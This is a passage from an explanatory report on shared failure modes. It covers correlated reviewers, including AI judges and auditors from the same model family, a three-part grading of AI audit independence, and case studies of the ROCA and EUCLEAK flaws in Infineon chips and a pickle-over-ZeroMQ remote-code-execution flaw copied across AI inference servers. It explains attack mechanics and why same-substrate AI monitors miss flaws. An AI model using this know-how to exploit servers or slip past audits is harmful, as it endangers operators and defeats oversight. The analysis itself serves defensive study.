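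Each of the ten audit conclusions is as reliable as before, since each product is still 95% likely to be sound. But together they don't support the same conclusion about the group. Suppose a hospital keeps a second booking assistant as a fallback for the first. If the two have nothing in common, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. If they share the common package, it is 2.1%, about eight times as high. An insurer covering all ten firms would expect the same number of flawed products with or without the common package, but with it would need far more cash in reserve to survive a bad year.

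In the model, finding a flaw in one product raises the chance that any other given product is flawed to 42% if they share the common package, but leaves it at 5% if they have nothing in common. A customer who hears of a serious flaw in a competing product should therefore find out which component it was in before relying on their own product's audit.

The model makes the simplifying assumption that a common flaw affects every system. In practice, one firm may have switched off the flawed feature, and another may never pass it any data from strangers. The assumption is even less accurate for separately written programs. Knight and Leveson never saw more than eight of their 27 fail on the same input. They also used random inputs, whereas an attacker can choose inputs that cause failures. A program that fails on one input in ten thousand is fairly reliable in ordinary use, but an attacker who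 finds such an input can use it every time, against every product that has the same fault.

### Reviewers with a common blind spot

The same arithmetic works for reviewers if a missed flaw takes the place of a flawed system. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply it to audits of AI agents, which other AI agents increasingly help to carry out. Let γ be the chance that a flaw falls in a blind spot that all the reviewers have, for instance because they run the same model. Let *q* be the chance that a reviewer misses a flaw outside the blind spot. The chance that all *k* reviewers miss it is

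γ + (1 − γ)q<sup>k</sup>

Extra reviewers shrink the second term and do nothing to the first, so the total never falls below γ.

Each of the hundred auditors with four hours has an 80% chance of missing a flaw. If their misses are independent, the chance that all hundred miss it is one in five billion. If half of each auditor's chance of a miss comes from a shared blind spot, γ is 0.4 and the chance that all hundred miss it is 40%.

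There is also a formula for how much a group of similar opinions is worth. If every pair of reviewers has correlation ρ (rho) between their misses, then the average of *n* opinions varies by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times as much as the average of *n* independent ones. The group is therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand reviewers are worth less than two independent ones.

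Real panels can come close to this. Guneet Kohli found in 2026 that nine language models from seven families, judging other models' answers, were worth about two independent votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that this implies a correlation of about 0.44. If each judge misses 10% of flaws, γ could be as high as 4.6%, which would make β about 0.46. In that case, 4.65% of flaws would get past all the judges on a panel of three and 4.64% would get past a panel of nine, so the six extra judges would catch almost no additional flaws.

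Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that Eckhardt and Lee's kind of explanation also fits the same data. It assumes no common blind spot, only that some flaws are harder to find than others. With the same average and the same correlation between pairs, nine judges would all miss only 0.94% of flaws, and adding more judges would keep helping. It takes data on panels of at least three reviewers, rather than pairs, to begin to distinguish the two explanations. The correlation among auditors could also be quite different, because Kohli's models were judging text.

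### Grading an audit's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander give an audit three separate grades, each from 0 to 3: who controls the auditor, what the auditor has in common with the audited system (its *substrate*), and how hard the evidence is to alter. Accountants' rules treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and system have in common | Who could falsify the evidence undetected |
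|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or the AI provider |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited organisation pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that invents records before anyone signs them |
| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor | No AI model, and fixed-rule checks that anyone can rerun | Only someone who compromises the hardware |

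The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor runs the audited firm's own model on logs that the system wrote about itself, the overall grade is 0. A firm that won't disclose which components it uses can't get more than 1 for substrate. The top grade for evidence assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's signatures, but the TEE.fail attack makes forgery possible.

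Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate how much these differences might matter. By their calculation, an internal audit team that uses a second AI agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs catches and reports 5.9% of the faults that leave a trace in those logs, and none of the others. An outside firm with better records but the same model family reaches 8.9% for most kinds of fault. An internal team with a different model, fixed-rule checks and hardware-signed records reaches at least 51.6%. On these numbers, the auditor's tools matter much more than whether the auditor is internal or external.

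Nobody measured the inputs to this calculation. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume, for example, that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a common cause and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. When they vary those two values over a plausible range, the 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. With a less generous assumption about the best substrate grade, the 51.6% falls to 30.6%, still well above the outside firm's figure. The ranking is therefore more believable than the percentages, though it depends on the model being roughly right.

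The overall grade can also mislead. The internal team with the different model gets only a 1 because of who employs it, yet in the common-cause model it outperforms an audit graded 2 on all three scales. Readers therefore need all three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander designed them for AI, but the question about substrate applies to any auditor. An auditor who verifies a firm's signed logs with the same cryptographic library the firm used to sign them is less independent, regardless of who pays for the audit.

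### Why nobody knows the beta factor for software

Safety engineers estimate beta factors with a checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, beta factors under the standard should be about 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of deliberately different designs. The 0.46 they derive from Kohli's judges is roughly ten times the top of that range, even though the judges came from seven model families. Nobody has an equivalent checklist, tested against real failures, for AI products that use the same packages.

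Collecting the data would be slow. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that to be 99% confident that a program fails on at most one use in a thousand, testers need about 4,600 uses in a row without a failure, and about 46,000 for one in ten thousand. After each repair, a cautious tester has to treat the program as new and start counting again. Joint failures are rarer than single ones, so measuring them takes even longer. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for the most demanding uses, no feasible experiment could show that separately written versions fail independently.

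Companies also seldom publish reliability data for critical systems. With security flaws, it is also hard to know which systems use the affected code, because component lists miss code that developers copied by hand. Certified chips are a partial exception, and researchers have measured how widely some certified components have spread.

Knight and Leveson's tables allow a rough estimate of the beta factor for separately written programs. Their counts add up to 18,962 failures across the 27 programs, and about 3,760 of those, or 20%, happened on an input where at least one other program also failed. This is not strictly a beta factor, because the programs never all failed together, but it shows that the common part can be substantial even among programs that share no code. It should be larger for a package that ten firms install.

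*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to measure dependence between a developer and a reviewer. Researchers would plant flaws unrelated to the developer, then compare the reviewer's miss rate on those flaws with its miss rate on the developer's own. If the reviewer misses the developer's flaws twice as often, the two probably share blind spots. The test would work for a human auditor, an AI model or a vulnerability scanner, and it seems much more practical than waiting for real failures to accumulate.

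### Whether everyone should use the same component

The arithmetic so far may seem to favor making systems as different as possible. *CyberInsecurity*, a 2003 report by Dan Geer and colleagues on the dominance of Microsoft's software, made that argument about operating systems. If nearly every computer runs the same operating system, one flaw can let an attacker into nearly all of them at once.

Defenders of common components reply that a component with many users gets more scrutiny. Suppose ten firms each write their own code for opening files, and each version has a 20% chance of a serious flaw. If the firms instead adopt one carefully reviewed package with a 2% chance, the expected number of flawed products falls from two to 0.2. But the chance that all ten are flawed at once rises from about one in ten million to 2%. The common package is clearly better for customers who use only one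 of the products, but it may be worse for a government that needs at least one of the ten to keep working.

The reply also depends on the scrutiny actually happening, which popularity doesn't guarantee. Nearly half of the AI projects that Korczynski and Korczynski reviewed showed no sign of earlier security work. A widely used package that nobody has reviewed is likely to have a flaw, and that flaw would harm many users.

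Shared code also has a real advantage, because one patch can repair it for every user. If the ten firms had written their own code, ten teams would have to find and fix their flaws separately, and some never would. But the patch doesn't reach old copies of libraries inside other packages, and fast patching doesn't help during the years before anyone finds a flaw. Fast patching matters most just after a fix comes out, because attackers can use the published fix to locate the flaw.

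According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used deliberately different software versions on its A320, A330 and A340, although certification didn't depend on it. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor. As of 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in systems with diverse software, but there was too little public data to tell whether spending the money elsewhere would have improved safety more.

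For AI products, diversity is probably worth paying for when one system is supposed to take over from another or check it. Elsewhere, a well-reviewed common component will usually be safer than anything a single firm writes for itself. Buyers who want diversity can't judge it by the name on the product. Ghanem points out that two organisations with separate staff, managers and budgets can meet the usual standard for independent verification and still license the same AI model. Likewise, the hospital's second booking assistant may come from a different firm but open files with the same package as the first. The hospital could ask both firms for their component lists and have one of them replace the shared package, which would cost far less than commissioning a completely separate system.

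## One flawed cryptographic library inside certified chips

Smartcard buyers can already look up some of what two products have in common, because the certificate for a card usually cites the certificate of the chip inside it. Researchers have used these citations to estimate how many certified products depend on the same component. They have also found two serious flaws, ROCA (2017) and EUCLEAK (2024), in the cryptographic library that the German manufacturer Infineon supplies for its security chips. The products are identity cards, passports, login keys and similar devices rather than AI systems, but they are the best-measured example of many certificates depending on one library.

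### How one evaluation builds on another

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the manufacturer writes the security target, and an accredited laboratory tests the product against it. A national authority, such as the BSI in Germany or ANSSI in France, then issues the certificate if the laboratory's findings support it. The process can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The manufacturer pays the laboratory. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) calls this a conflict of interest because it gives laboratories a reason to pass products that should fail.

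A smartcard has several layers. The bottom layer is the chip, often with a cryptographic library from its manufacturer. An operating system runs on the chip, and an application, such as the program that makes the card a passport, runs on the operating system. In a composite evaluation, laboratories examine these layers one at a time, normally starting with the chip.

When another company builds a passport on a chip and library that already have a certificate, the laboratory evaluating the passport tests the new software and checks that it uses the chip as the chip's certificate requires. It does not evaluate the library's cryptography again. According to *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), this gives companies a strong motive to cite other certificates. To keep the chip's result up to date, the German and Dutch authorities require a re-evaluation of the oldest certificate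 in the chain every 18 months.

If the chip's laboratory overlooks a flaw in the library, every certificate built on the chip contains the same mistake. A single shared review of a software package has the same weakness.

### ROCA: primes with too little randomness

RSA is a widely used method for signatures and encryption. To make an RSA key, a chip picks two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product. Anyone who can factor the product into *p* and *q* can sign and decrypt as the key's owner. No published method can do this in a reasonable time if the primes are large and random enough.

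The primes from Infineon's library were not random enough. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that they all have the form

p = k × M + (65537<sup>a</sup> mod M)

Here *M* is a fixed number, the product of the first several primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on), and "mod *M*" means the remainder after division by *M*. Only *k* and *a* differ from one prime to the next. Because *M* is nearly as large as the prime, *k* can vary only within a small range. In a 512-bit key each prime is 256 bits long, but *k* and *a* together supply only 99 bits of randomness.

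The pattern is visible with just the first four primes, whose product is 210. An ordinary large prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210. A prime from Infineon's library can leave only 12 of them, because its remainder always matches that of a power of 65537. The product of two such primes has the same property, so the pattern is visible in the public key. One ordinary key in four would also show this pattern by chance. Nemec and colleagues test for the first 39 primes at once, which reduces the chance of a false alarm to about one in 2<sup>154</sup>. The test takes microseconds, so owners could easily find their weak keys, but attackers could also use it to pick targets.

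The structure also made many of the keys breakable. The mathematician Don Coppersmith had shown that someone who knows half the bits of one prime can compute the rest. For Infineon's primes, knowing the remainder after division by *M* provides far more information than that. There are too many possible remainders to try, but Nemec and colleagues found that a smaller part of the structure still provides enough information to compute the prime, with far fewer possibilities to try. They estimated that breaking a 1024-bit key would cost at most $76 in rented computing, and a 2048-bit key, the most common length in 2017, at most about $40,000. A 4096-bit key would take their method more than a billion years of processor time. The attacker needs only the public key, not physical access to the device.

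Infineon probably chose this structure to save time, since searching for random primes is slow on a smartcard. The attack doesn't work on a similar published method by Joye and Paillier, which picks a new random number where Infineon's library always uses 65537.

Nemec and colleagues noticed odd statistics in keys exported from Infineon's cards and worked out the formula from such keys alone, without seeing the library's code. An evaluation laboratory could have generated the same kind of keys, so ROCA looks like a flaw that evaluators missed rather than the result of a later change in what people knew. RSA itself remained sound, whereas in other cases the primitive is weak. Keys generated by another library were safe even on Infineon's chips.

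The researchers looked for the pattern wherever they could get public keys or devices:

| What they examined | Sample | With the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian identity cards | 130,152 citizens | 71,417 keys (55%) |
| Estonian e-resident cards | 4,414 people | All |
| Estonian mobile identities | 30,471 citizens | None |
| Laptops with a TPM | 41 | 10 |
| Programmable smartcards | 25, six with Infineon chips | 2 |
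| Payment cards | 13, six with Infineon chips | None |
| PGP keys, used for email and signatures | About 9 million | 2,892 |
| GitHub developers' login keys | 4.7 million | 447 |

The Estonian figures are the most reliable, because the researchers could draw a random sample from Estonia's public directory. They also found two weak identity cards from Slovakia, but couldn't tell whether all Slovak cards had the flaw or only one production series. An Infineon chip doesn't by itself mean that a card has weak keys, since none of the six payment cards with Infineon chips had keys of this form. Most of the weak PGP keys seem to have come from the YubiKey 4, a small device for logging in and signing. About a third of the weak PGP keys were of a length that the attack could break in practice.

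Nemec and colleagues reported in *ROCA* (2017) that they had confirmed about 760,000 weak keys by the time of the public announcement. They estimated that at least tens of millions of devices had the flaw.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that stores a computer's keys and signs reports about the software the computer has started. An attacker who broke the signing key could forge a report to hide malicious software. ROCA would therefore compromise the evidence of an auditor who relied on such reports. TEE.fail later raised the same problem for attestation keys in processors.

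Infineon learned of the flaw in February 2017, and the researchers announced it in October. Microsoft, Google, HP and other companies released updates. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) recommended replacing weak keys and devices. Smartcards were harder to fix than computers because the library is often stored in read-only memory. Estonia blocked the affected identity cards on November 3 and began issuing new digital certificates for them, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). Those certificates tie a key to a citizen and are separate from Common Criteria certificates.

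### EUCLEAK: a calculation whose timing revealed the secret

The second flaw was in another part of Infineon's library, the code for a signature scheme called ECDSA. For each signature, the chip draws a fresh secret number *k* and computes

s = k<sup>−1</sup>(h + rd) mod n

where *h* is a fingerprint of the message, *d* is the owner's private key, *n* is a public constant and *r* is a number derived from *k*. The signature consists of *r* and *s*, so anyone can see both. Someone who also learned *k* for a single signature could solve the equation for *d* and sign as the owner from then on.

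The term *k*<sup>−1</sup> is the modular inverse of *k*, the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by *k* and divided by *n*. Modulo 7, for example, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 15 leaves a remainder of 1. Infineon's library finds the inverse by a long chain of divisions, a method that goes back to Euclid. The time each division takes depends on the numbers and can be measured from the chip's faint electromagnetic signals. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) found that these timings reveal enough to recover *k*. Infineon had tried to disguise *k* by first multiplying it by a random number, but at 32 bits that number was too short to help.

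Unlike ROCA, this attack requires physical access. The attacker must have the device for a few minutes, open its case and record its signals with equipment that costs about €10,000. Analysing the recording then takes between an hour and a day. If the device is only a second step after a password, the attacker needs the password too. Roche therefore advised owners to keep using their devices, since even a flawed one protects better than a password alone against fake login pages, a much more common danger.

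Roche, of the French security firm NinjaLab, carried out the full attack on a YubiKey 5Ci and a Feitian smartcard. Tests on two newer Infineon products gave strong signs of the same flaw. Roche concluded that every Infineon security chip running the company's library was probably vulnerable, which Infineon neither confirmed nor denied. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group later reproduced the attack in two weeks.

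Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. Between 2010 and 2024, the chips and the flawed part of the library went through about 80 evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis, level 4 for TPMs and level 5 for the rest.

The laboratories had some excuse for missing the flaw. Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on this version of Euclid's method, and some published research had treated that version as safe. The project took two years, with long pauses, and Roche abandoned it in the summer of 2023 before resuming it. But the uneven timing was visible early on, and Roche found it surprising in such a sensitive calculation. A long-standing rule in cryptography is that the time a calculation takes should not depend on a secret. "Missed flaw" therefore seems the fairer name, although the method for exploiting it was new.

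The laboratories may also have had better access than Roche, who notes that laboratories can read the library's source code during an evaluation. However, Nemec and colleagues reported that Infineon supplied its RSA code only in compiled form, even for certification. The two statements may refer to different evaluations, since a laboratory testing a chip could receive more material than a laboratory testing a product built on that chip.

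Roche's chart of the evaluations lists 77 certification reports. The evaluations all followed the same standard and were surely not independent. Many were repeat certifications of the same chip, including seven between 2015 and 2024 for one pair of closely related models, and laboratories can reuse earlier results. Outsiders can't tell how much each laboratory tested for itself, because the laboratories keep their methods and results confidential. If the evaluations had been independent, each with a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 77 missed it would have been 0.9<sup>77</sup>, or about one in 3,300.

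### What happened to the certificates

Roche told Infineon, both device makers, the BSI and ANSSI about the flaw in April 2024 and published it on September 3. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and began shipping the new version in May. Owners of older YubiKeys cannot update them. Yubico said it would decide on replacements case by case, and heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reported that the company had refused the first individuals who asked.

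Infineon repaired the flaw by making the random number that disguises *k* much longer. The company offered Roche a repaired TPM to test, but Roche declined because the repair would be hard to verify without the source code. Roche left the job to the evaluation laboratories. The assurance that the new library is safe therefore comes from the same kind of evaluation that missed the flaw in the old one, though this time the laboratories knew where to look.

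The BSI issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with repaired software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. The BSI was still analysing other products that use Infineon's chips and library, which required coordinating with manufacturers and laboratories. It told heise online that manufacturers inform their own customers about updates, and that some products may need "risk management" instead. German identity documents were not at risk, because none combine Infineon's chips with its library.

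By March 2025 there were twelve new certificates, nine for chips and three for TPMs, according to conference slides by Roche (2025), also titled *EUCLEAK*. Infineon had repaired the library for its newer chips but not for the oldest affected family, which includes the chip in the YubiKey 5. It had made no public statement about the flaw.

A new certificate covers the repaired version but doesn't fix cards already in use. It may also be hard to interpret. In October 2024, the BSI (2024) certified a newer version of one of the chips on Roche's list until July 2028. The certificate's title includes the phrase "with optional libraries", but a buyer can't tell from it which version of the library is covered, or whether a product built on the chip uses that library. A certificate isn't a guarantee, either. The BSI (2024) signed one for another Infineon chip on September 4, the day after Roche's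 publication, with a notice that the BSI neither endorses the product nor gives any warranty.

After a flaw was discovered, some manufacturers kept or regained a certificate by narrowing its scope to exclude the flawed part, instead of repairing the part and having it certified again. Janovsky and colleagues accept that this can be justified when nobody can update the component, but they consider the practice worrying in general. The narrower certificate may be accurate, but if the flawed part stays in the product and customers still use it, the missed flaw has become a scope gap.

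Manufacturers can also report small changes in a maintenance update, which doesn't require a full evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 of these updates for products found to have a vulnerability after certification. One manufacturer left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions to keep it switched off. Another update, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was first certified. Several manufacturers argued that a flaw lay outside the certified scope, but gave their reasons only in unpublished impact analyses.

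The scope of a certification can also be too narrow from the start. One network camera was certified in Norway on the assumption that no attacker can connect a malicious device to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably didn't test the camera's network connection, which many buyers would expect it to attack first.

### How many products depend on one chip

ROCA partly inspired researchers, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, to measure how far such a flaw could spread. Their sec-certs project downloads the public documents for all Common Criteria certificates and extracts the data. Janovsky and colleagues used this data to build a reference graph of the 5,394 products certified by November 1, 2023. Each of the graph's 2,712 arrows runs from one product to another whose certificate number appears in the first product's certification report or security target.

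A product may cite another because it contains the other as a component, or only because it is a newer version of it. To tell these cases apart, two researchers labelled 400 references by hand, agreeing on 94% and settling the rest by discussion. They used these examples to train a program that classifies each reference by the sentences around it and is wrong about one time in ten.

Most of the component references are between smartcards. In the graph, 1,080 smartcards (62%) cite another certified product as a component, compared with 69 products (under 3%) in the categories unrelated to smartcards. Operating systems also have many components, but those components are rarely certified themselves, so the graph doesn't show them.

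A component's *reach* is the number of certified products that depend on it, directly or through other products. The component with the greatest reach, 77 products, is an Infineon chip (certificate number BSI-DSZ-CC-0813-2012) whose version of the library has the ROCA flaw. Roche's list of chips affected by EUCLEAK includes the same certificate number, though under a different chip name, so some of the 77 products may have both flaws.

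The ten components with the greatest reach are all chips, and together they support 196 other products. That is less than 4% of the 5,394 products in the graph, but many products in the graph have expired certificates. Of the smartcards with valid certificates in November 2023, 23% relied on the ten components most used at that time.

*Chain of trust* also uses a 10% figure in two different ways. In the summary, a dozen components support at least 10% of "the whole ecosystem", which would mean all certified products. In the detailed results, the figure is a share of active smartcards, the number of components is ten, and the share has stayed above 10% since 2004. These claims differ because smartcards make up only about a third of all certificates. The detailed results support the smartcard claim more directly.

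A reference doesn't prove that a flaw would spread. To see how often it might, the researchers looked at groups of at least ten connected products and read the references leading to the component with the greatest reach in each group they examined. Of 245 references, 170 (69%) came from products that used the whole component. In the others, a product might share only some parts with the cited one, or be a newer version of it. The researchers left out the largest group, with 707 products, because it was too big to check by hand, so the 69% may not hold where the most products are connected.

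As with software packages, a product that contains the whole chip may never call the flawed function. A passport that signs only with ECDSA, for example, would be safe from ROCA. The 69% measures how far a flaw could spread, so it is not a beta factor, which is the share of failures that have a common cause.

The researchers also used the graph to check the 18-month rule, by comparing the date of each composite smartcard certificate with the dates of the certificates it cited. In the Dutch scheme, 1% of products broke the rule, compared with 19% in the French scheme and 23% in the German one. The French figure fell to 4% for products certified since 2020, but the German figure did not improve in the same way. Janovsky and colleagues had no clear explanation for the differences, though unpublished re-evaluations may account for some of them.

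Following the rule would not have been enough to find either of Infineon's flaws, since repeated evaluations missed both. The rule is mainly useful for making laboratories test old components against newly published attacks, so the German figure is a real concern, because many of the most widely used chips have German certificates.

Some products cite certificates that are no longer valid. Janovsky and colleagues found 14 products that were certified after certificates for components they contained had been archived. Eight of the certificates they examined were for versions of one device, the KoCoBox MED+, and the latest was issued almost three years after the certificate for the device's smartcard was archived. In another case, authorities archived four certificates after someone found a flaw, but manufacturers then used the old evaluation results to get new certificates quickly.

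### Finding the affected products

Janovsky and colleagues argue that the dense references among certified smartcards improve security, because an independent laboratory has evaluated each shared component and anyone can follow the references to see which products a new flaw might affect. Most ordinary software offers less of both advantages, but developers can update it much faster, because any significant change to a certified product requires another formal evaluation.

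The references do save time. When researchers at NinjaLab found an earlier flaw, in chips from the manufacturer NXP, they spent half a day to a day searching for similar certified products. With the sec-certs tool, the same search took Janovsky and colleagues 15 minutes and found 15 more certificates that cited the vulnerable library. For ROCA, the tool linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw's CVE entry and found another 119 that cited those 16. A plain search of the official Common Criteria website for the library's version number returned 32 certificates.

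Smartcard buyers need this help more than most, because the usual vulnerability databases hardly cover their products. Janovsky and colleagues could match only two distinct flaws, ROCA and the NXP one, to certified smartcards. The industry doesn't rely on CVEs to report its flaws, so a scan that finds no match is very weak evidence that a card is free of flaws. The ROCA entry was also misleading at first. It gave the library version but listed only TPMs as affected, although most of Infineon's smartcards had the flaw too.

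But a reference graph helps only people who start from the right component, as Estonia's experience shows. In June 2017, four months before the public announcement, EU governments received a memo about a flaw at an Austrian health-care provider. It named two smartcard products and mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library, but it didn't name Infineon. The Estonian government didn't realise that its own identity cards had the same flaw until early September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could vote online with those cards.

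Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the Estonian card from the memo by following references. The two products in the memo led them to two Infineon chips, and those chips led to more than a hundred other certificates. The Estonian card was not among them, because it used a different certified chip with the same library. They found it only by starting from every chip with that version of the library, and they had to understand the flaw to know to start there. If the memo had included the library's name and version, Estonia might have had the summer to prepare.

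To make such searches easier, Janovsky and colleagues recommend that manufacturers define more clearly, in a machine-readable format, which parts of a product the certificate covers. They also recommend that manufacturers publish their impact analyses and list every vulnerability they considered, including those they regard as out of scope. They would like laboratories to document their tests well enough for others to repeat them, which would also help show why about 80 evaluations missed the flaw behind EUCLEAK.

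These measures help only after somebody has found the flaw. To limit the damage from undiscovered flaws, Nemec and colleagues suggest generating each key with two or more independent implementations. In one proposal, the card's manufacturer and its owner each contribute half of the key, so a weakness in the manufacturer's half would not be enough to break the key. The two halves would need to come from truly different code. The method also requires changes to existing protocols, so it suits new systems better than the millions of cards already in use.

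## One unsafe piece of code copied between AI inference servers

Researchers could search for products that used Infineon's flawed library because it had a name and a version number, but copied source code has neither. In November 2025, Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, described a flaw it calls ShadowMQ. Six programs for running AI models, including ones from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft, contained nearly identical unsafe code. An attacker who could send a message to the affected part of one of these programs could run commands on the server.

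### How loading data can run a program

An inference server is a program that runs a trained AI model for users. It keeps the model in the memory of one or more graphics processors, accepts prompts and returns the model's output. A large model may need several machines, so the parts of the server constantly pass messages to each other. All six programs did this with ZeroMQ, a general messaging library whose Python version is called pyzmq.

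Before one part of an inference server can send another a Python object, such as a batch of prompts, it has to turn the object into bytes, and Python's built-in tool for this is pickle. A pickled message contains data and instructions for rebuilding the object, which name a function to call and the values to give it. To rebuild a date, for example, Python might call its date function with a year, a month and a day. But the instructions can name almost any function, including the one that runs commands on the computer, so an attacker can write a message that runs a command as soon as Python loads it. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, strongly discourages using pickle and recommends formats such as JSON, which hold only data.

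Pickle does little harm between programs that trust each other, but the affected servers loaded pickled messages from network sockets (endpoints through which machines exchange data) without checking who had sent them. This mistake is easy to make because pyzmq has a function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and immediately unpickles it.

Checking a message's type after loading it doesn't prevent the attack. LMDeploy, another inference server, did this check, but by then an attacker's command would already have run, according to *CVE-2026-76850*.

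### How the code spread

The first case was in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. According to Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050*, the firm reported the flaw on September 29, 2024, and Meta released a fixed version on October 10. The maintainer of pyzmq agreed that this use of `recv_pyobj` was unsafe, but thought the mistake was in Llama Stack, which called the function on an open socket. The pyzmq project then added a clear warning to its documentation.

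Oligo Security later found the same combination of pickle and unauthenticated ZeroMQ sockets in five more programs, and traced some of it to copying. In SGLang, a popular inference server, the flawed file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", which is another popular server. Modular's Max Server borrowed code from both. SGLang lists xAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure among its adopters, so a flaw in that file could affect many firms, though the list doesn't show which of them used the affected features.

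The researchers first noticed the pattern in Llama Stack, but they document copying from vLLM to SGLang and from those two to Max Server. The published evidence doesn't establish that the Llama Stack flaw was the root cause of the others, as The Hacker News claimed. The researchers show no copied file or comment for NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM or Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. Their developers may have copied code as well, or they may have made the same mistake independently, as Knight and Leveson's students often did.

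The pattern has also appeared outside the original six. Averlon's *CVE-2026-49121* describes it in the file `shm_broadcast.py` in AITER, a library for AMD's AI chips. The flawed file in vLLM has the same name, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), and both projects use the same two types of ZeroMQ socket. AITER's file is therefore probably a copy or a close relative, but neither advisory mentions copying. KTransformers, another program for running language models, got a CVE for a similar flaw in April 2026, according to *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software.

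### What each project did about it

| Project | CVE | Date of fix | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 10, 2024 | JSON instead of pickle |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | April 29, 2025 | A check that the sender knows a secret key |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Flawed code not repaired | Affected engine off by default since version 0.8.0 |
| Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | msgpack, a data format, instead of pickle |
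| SGLang | None listed for the copied file | Not fully fixed in November 2025 | Incomplete |
| Sarathi-Serve | None listed | Unfixed in November 2025 | None |

The TensorRT-LLM date is the date of NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025). The date of Max Server's fix and the last two rows come from Oligo Security.

The firm also lists vLLM's flaw as fixed, but vLLM's maintainers decided not to repair the code, according to their advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) reproduces. They explain that a repair would have been invasive and that the flaw affects only an older engine, and only when it splits a model across several machines. In that setup, the secondary machines load pickled messages from a primary one. An attacker who had taken over the primary machine could take over the others too, and an attacker elsewhere on the network might do so by redirecting the secondary machines' traffic.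 The maintainers advise anyone who runs vLLM this way to keep it on a secure network.

SGLang's problems continued after November 2025 in other parts of its code. Orca Security, another security vendor, counted more than 20 places where SGLang unpickled data. In February 2026, Orca researcher Igor Stepansky reported two that attackers could reach over a network. Different teams within the project maintained the two pieces of code, so Stepansky warned that the fixes might come at different times. Version 0.5.10 fixed both, according to CERT/CC.

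In May, the security firm Antiproof reported another unsafe pickle socket in SGLang, with no patch available. In July, CERT/CC reported one more, also without a patch, in *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026). By then, SGLang's maintainers had started moving their code to msgpack, but pickle was still the default.

### How exposed real servers were

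Meta, NVIDIA and vLLM's maintainers all acknowledged the flaws in their own software, and Oligo Security recorded successful attacks on its own test installations of TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. It is much less clear how many servers an attacker could have taken over, and Oligo gave no figure for vulnerable inference servers. The firm searched the internet for the bytes that open a ZeroMQ connection and found thousands of reachable sockets, some of which it says clearly belonged to inference servers in production. However, many other kinds of program use ZeroMQ, and a reachable socket doesn't show that the program behind it unpickles what it receives.

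It also has a commercial reason to emphasize the danger, since its product monitors running programs for this kind of attack. Others rated some of the flaws lower. Meta gave the one in Llama Stack a severity of 6.3 out of 10, while the security company Snyk gave it 9.3. According to NVIDIA's description in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), an attacker needs local access to the server to exploit the TensorRT-LLM flaw. Max Server was vulnerable only with an experimental feature switched on, and the two SGLang flaws reported in February 2026 don't affect a default installation that handles only text.

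Safe defaults don't always protect users. As Antiproof points out about the flaw it published in May, SGLang by default accepts connections only from the same machine. But every serving example in SGLang's installation guide changes that setting to accept connections from anywhere. A firm that turned on image generation and copied the official instructions would have opened the unsafe socket to any machine that could reach the server.

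The evidence of actual attacks is thin and partly contradictory. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the Llama Stack flaw (GCVE, 2024) or the Max Server flaw (GCVE, 2025), but it made both assessments one day after the CVE came out, which was too early to say much about later attacks. Positive Technologies' *PT-2024-33890 · Python · Pickle* (2024), updated in April 2026, describes the Llama Stack flaw as actively exploited. These entries don't show whether a particular firm's server was attacked, so a firm that ran an affected version would have to check its own logs.

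### How three scans can all come back clean

Suppose three firms asked their auditors in September 2025 to check their inference servers. The first firm used SGLang, the second used a version of Max Server older than 25.6, and the third used vLLM 0.9.2. All three servers contained the unsafe code.

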